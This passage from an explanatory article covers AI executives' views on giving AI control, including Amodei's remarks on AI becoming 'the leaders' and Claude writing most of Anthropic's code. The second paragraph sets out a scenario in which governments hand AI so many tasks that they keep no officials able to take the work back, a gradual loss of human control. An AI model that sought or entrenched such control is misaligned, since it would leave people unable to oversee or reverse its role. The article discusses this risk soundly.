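Some of Amodei's earlier remarks sound different. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become "the leaders" and give orders to people and other AI systems, though predicting this doesn't mean he endorses it. In February 2026 he said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he distinguishes letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug from letting it run the world.

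That distinction is clear for cars but less so for much of what governments do. Deciding which hospitals get scarce electricity, or which tax returns to investigate, is a specific task and also part of governing. An AI might do each of these jobs better than the officials it replaced. But if a government gave the AI hundreds of such jobs and dismissed the officials, the government might have no one left who could take the work back. People would then have given up control through a series of sensible decisions, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

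All three executives also run all or part of a company that competes to sell more capable and independent AI systems. Amodei accused some unnamed AI chief executives of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without changing their products. Wang acknowledged that keeping people in charge would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

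Anthropic has already handed much of the work of building AI to Claude. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely on its own, but he hasn't said how much of that work he would let it do.
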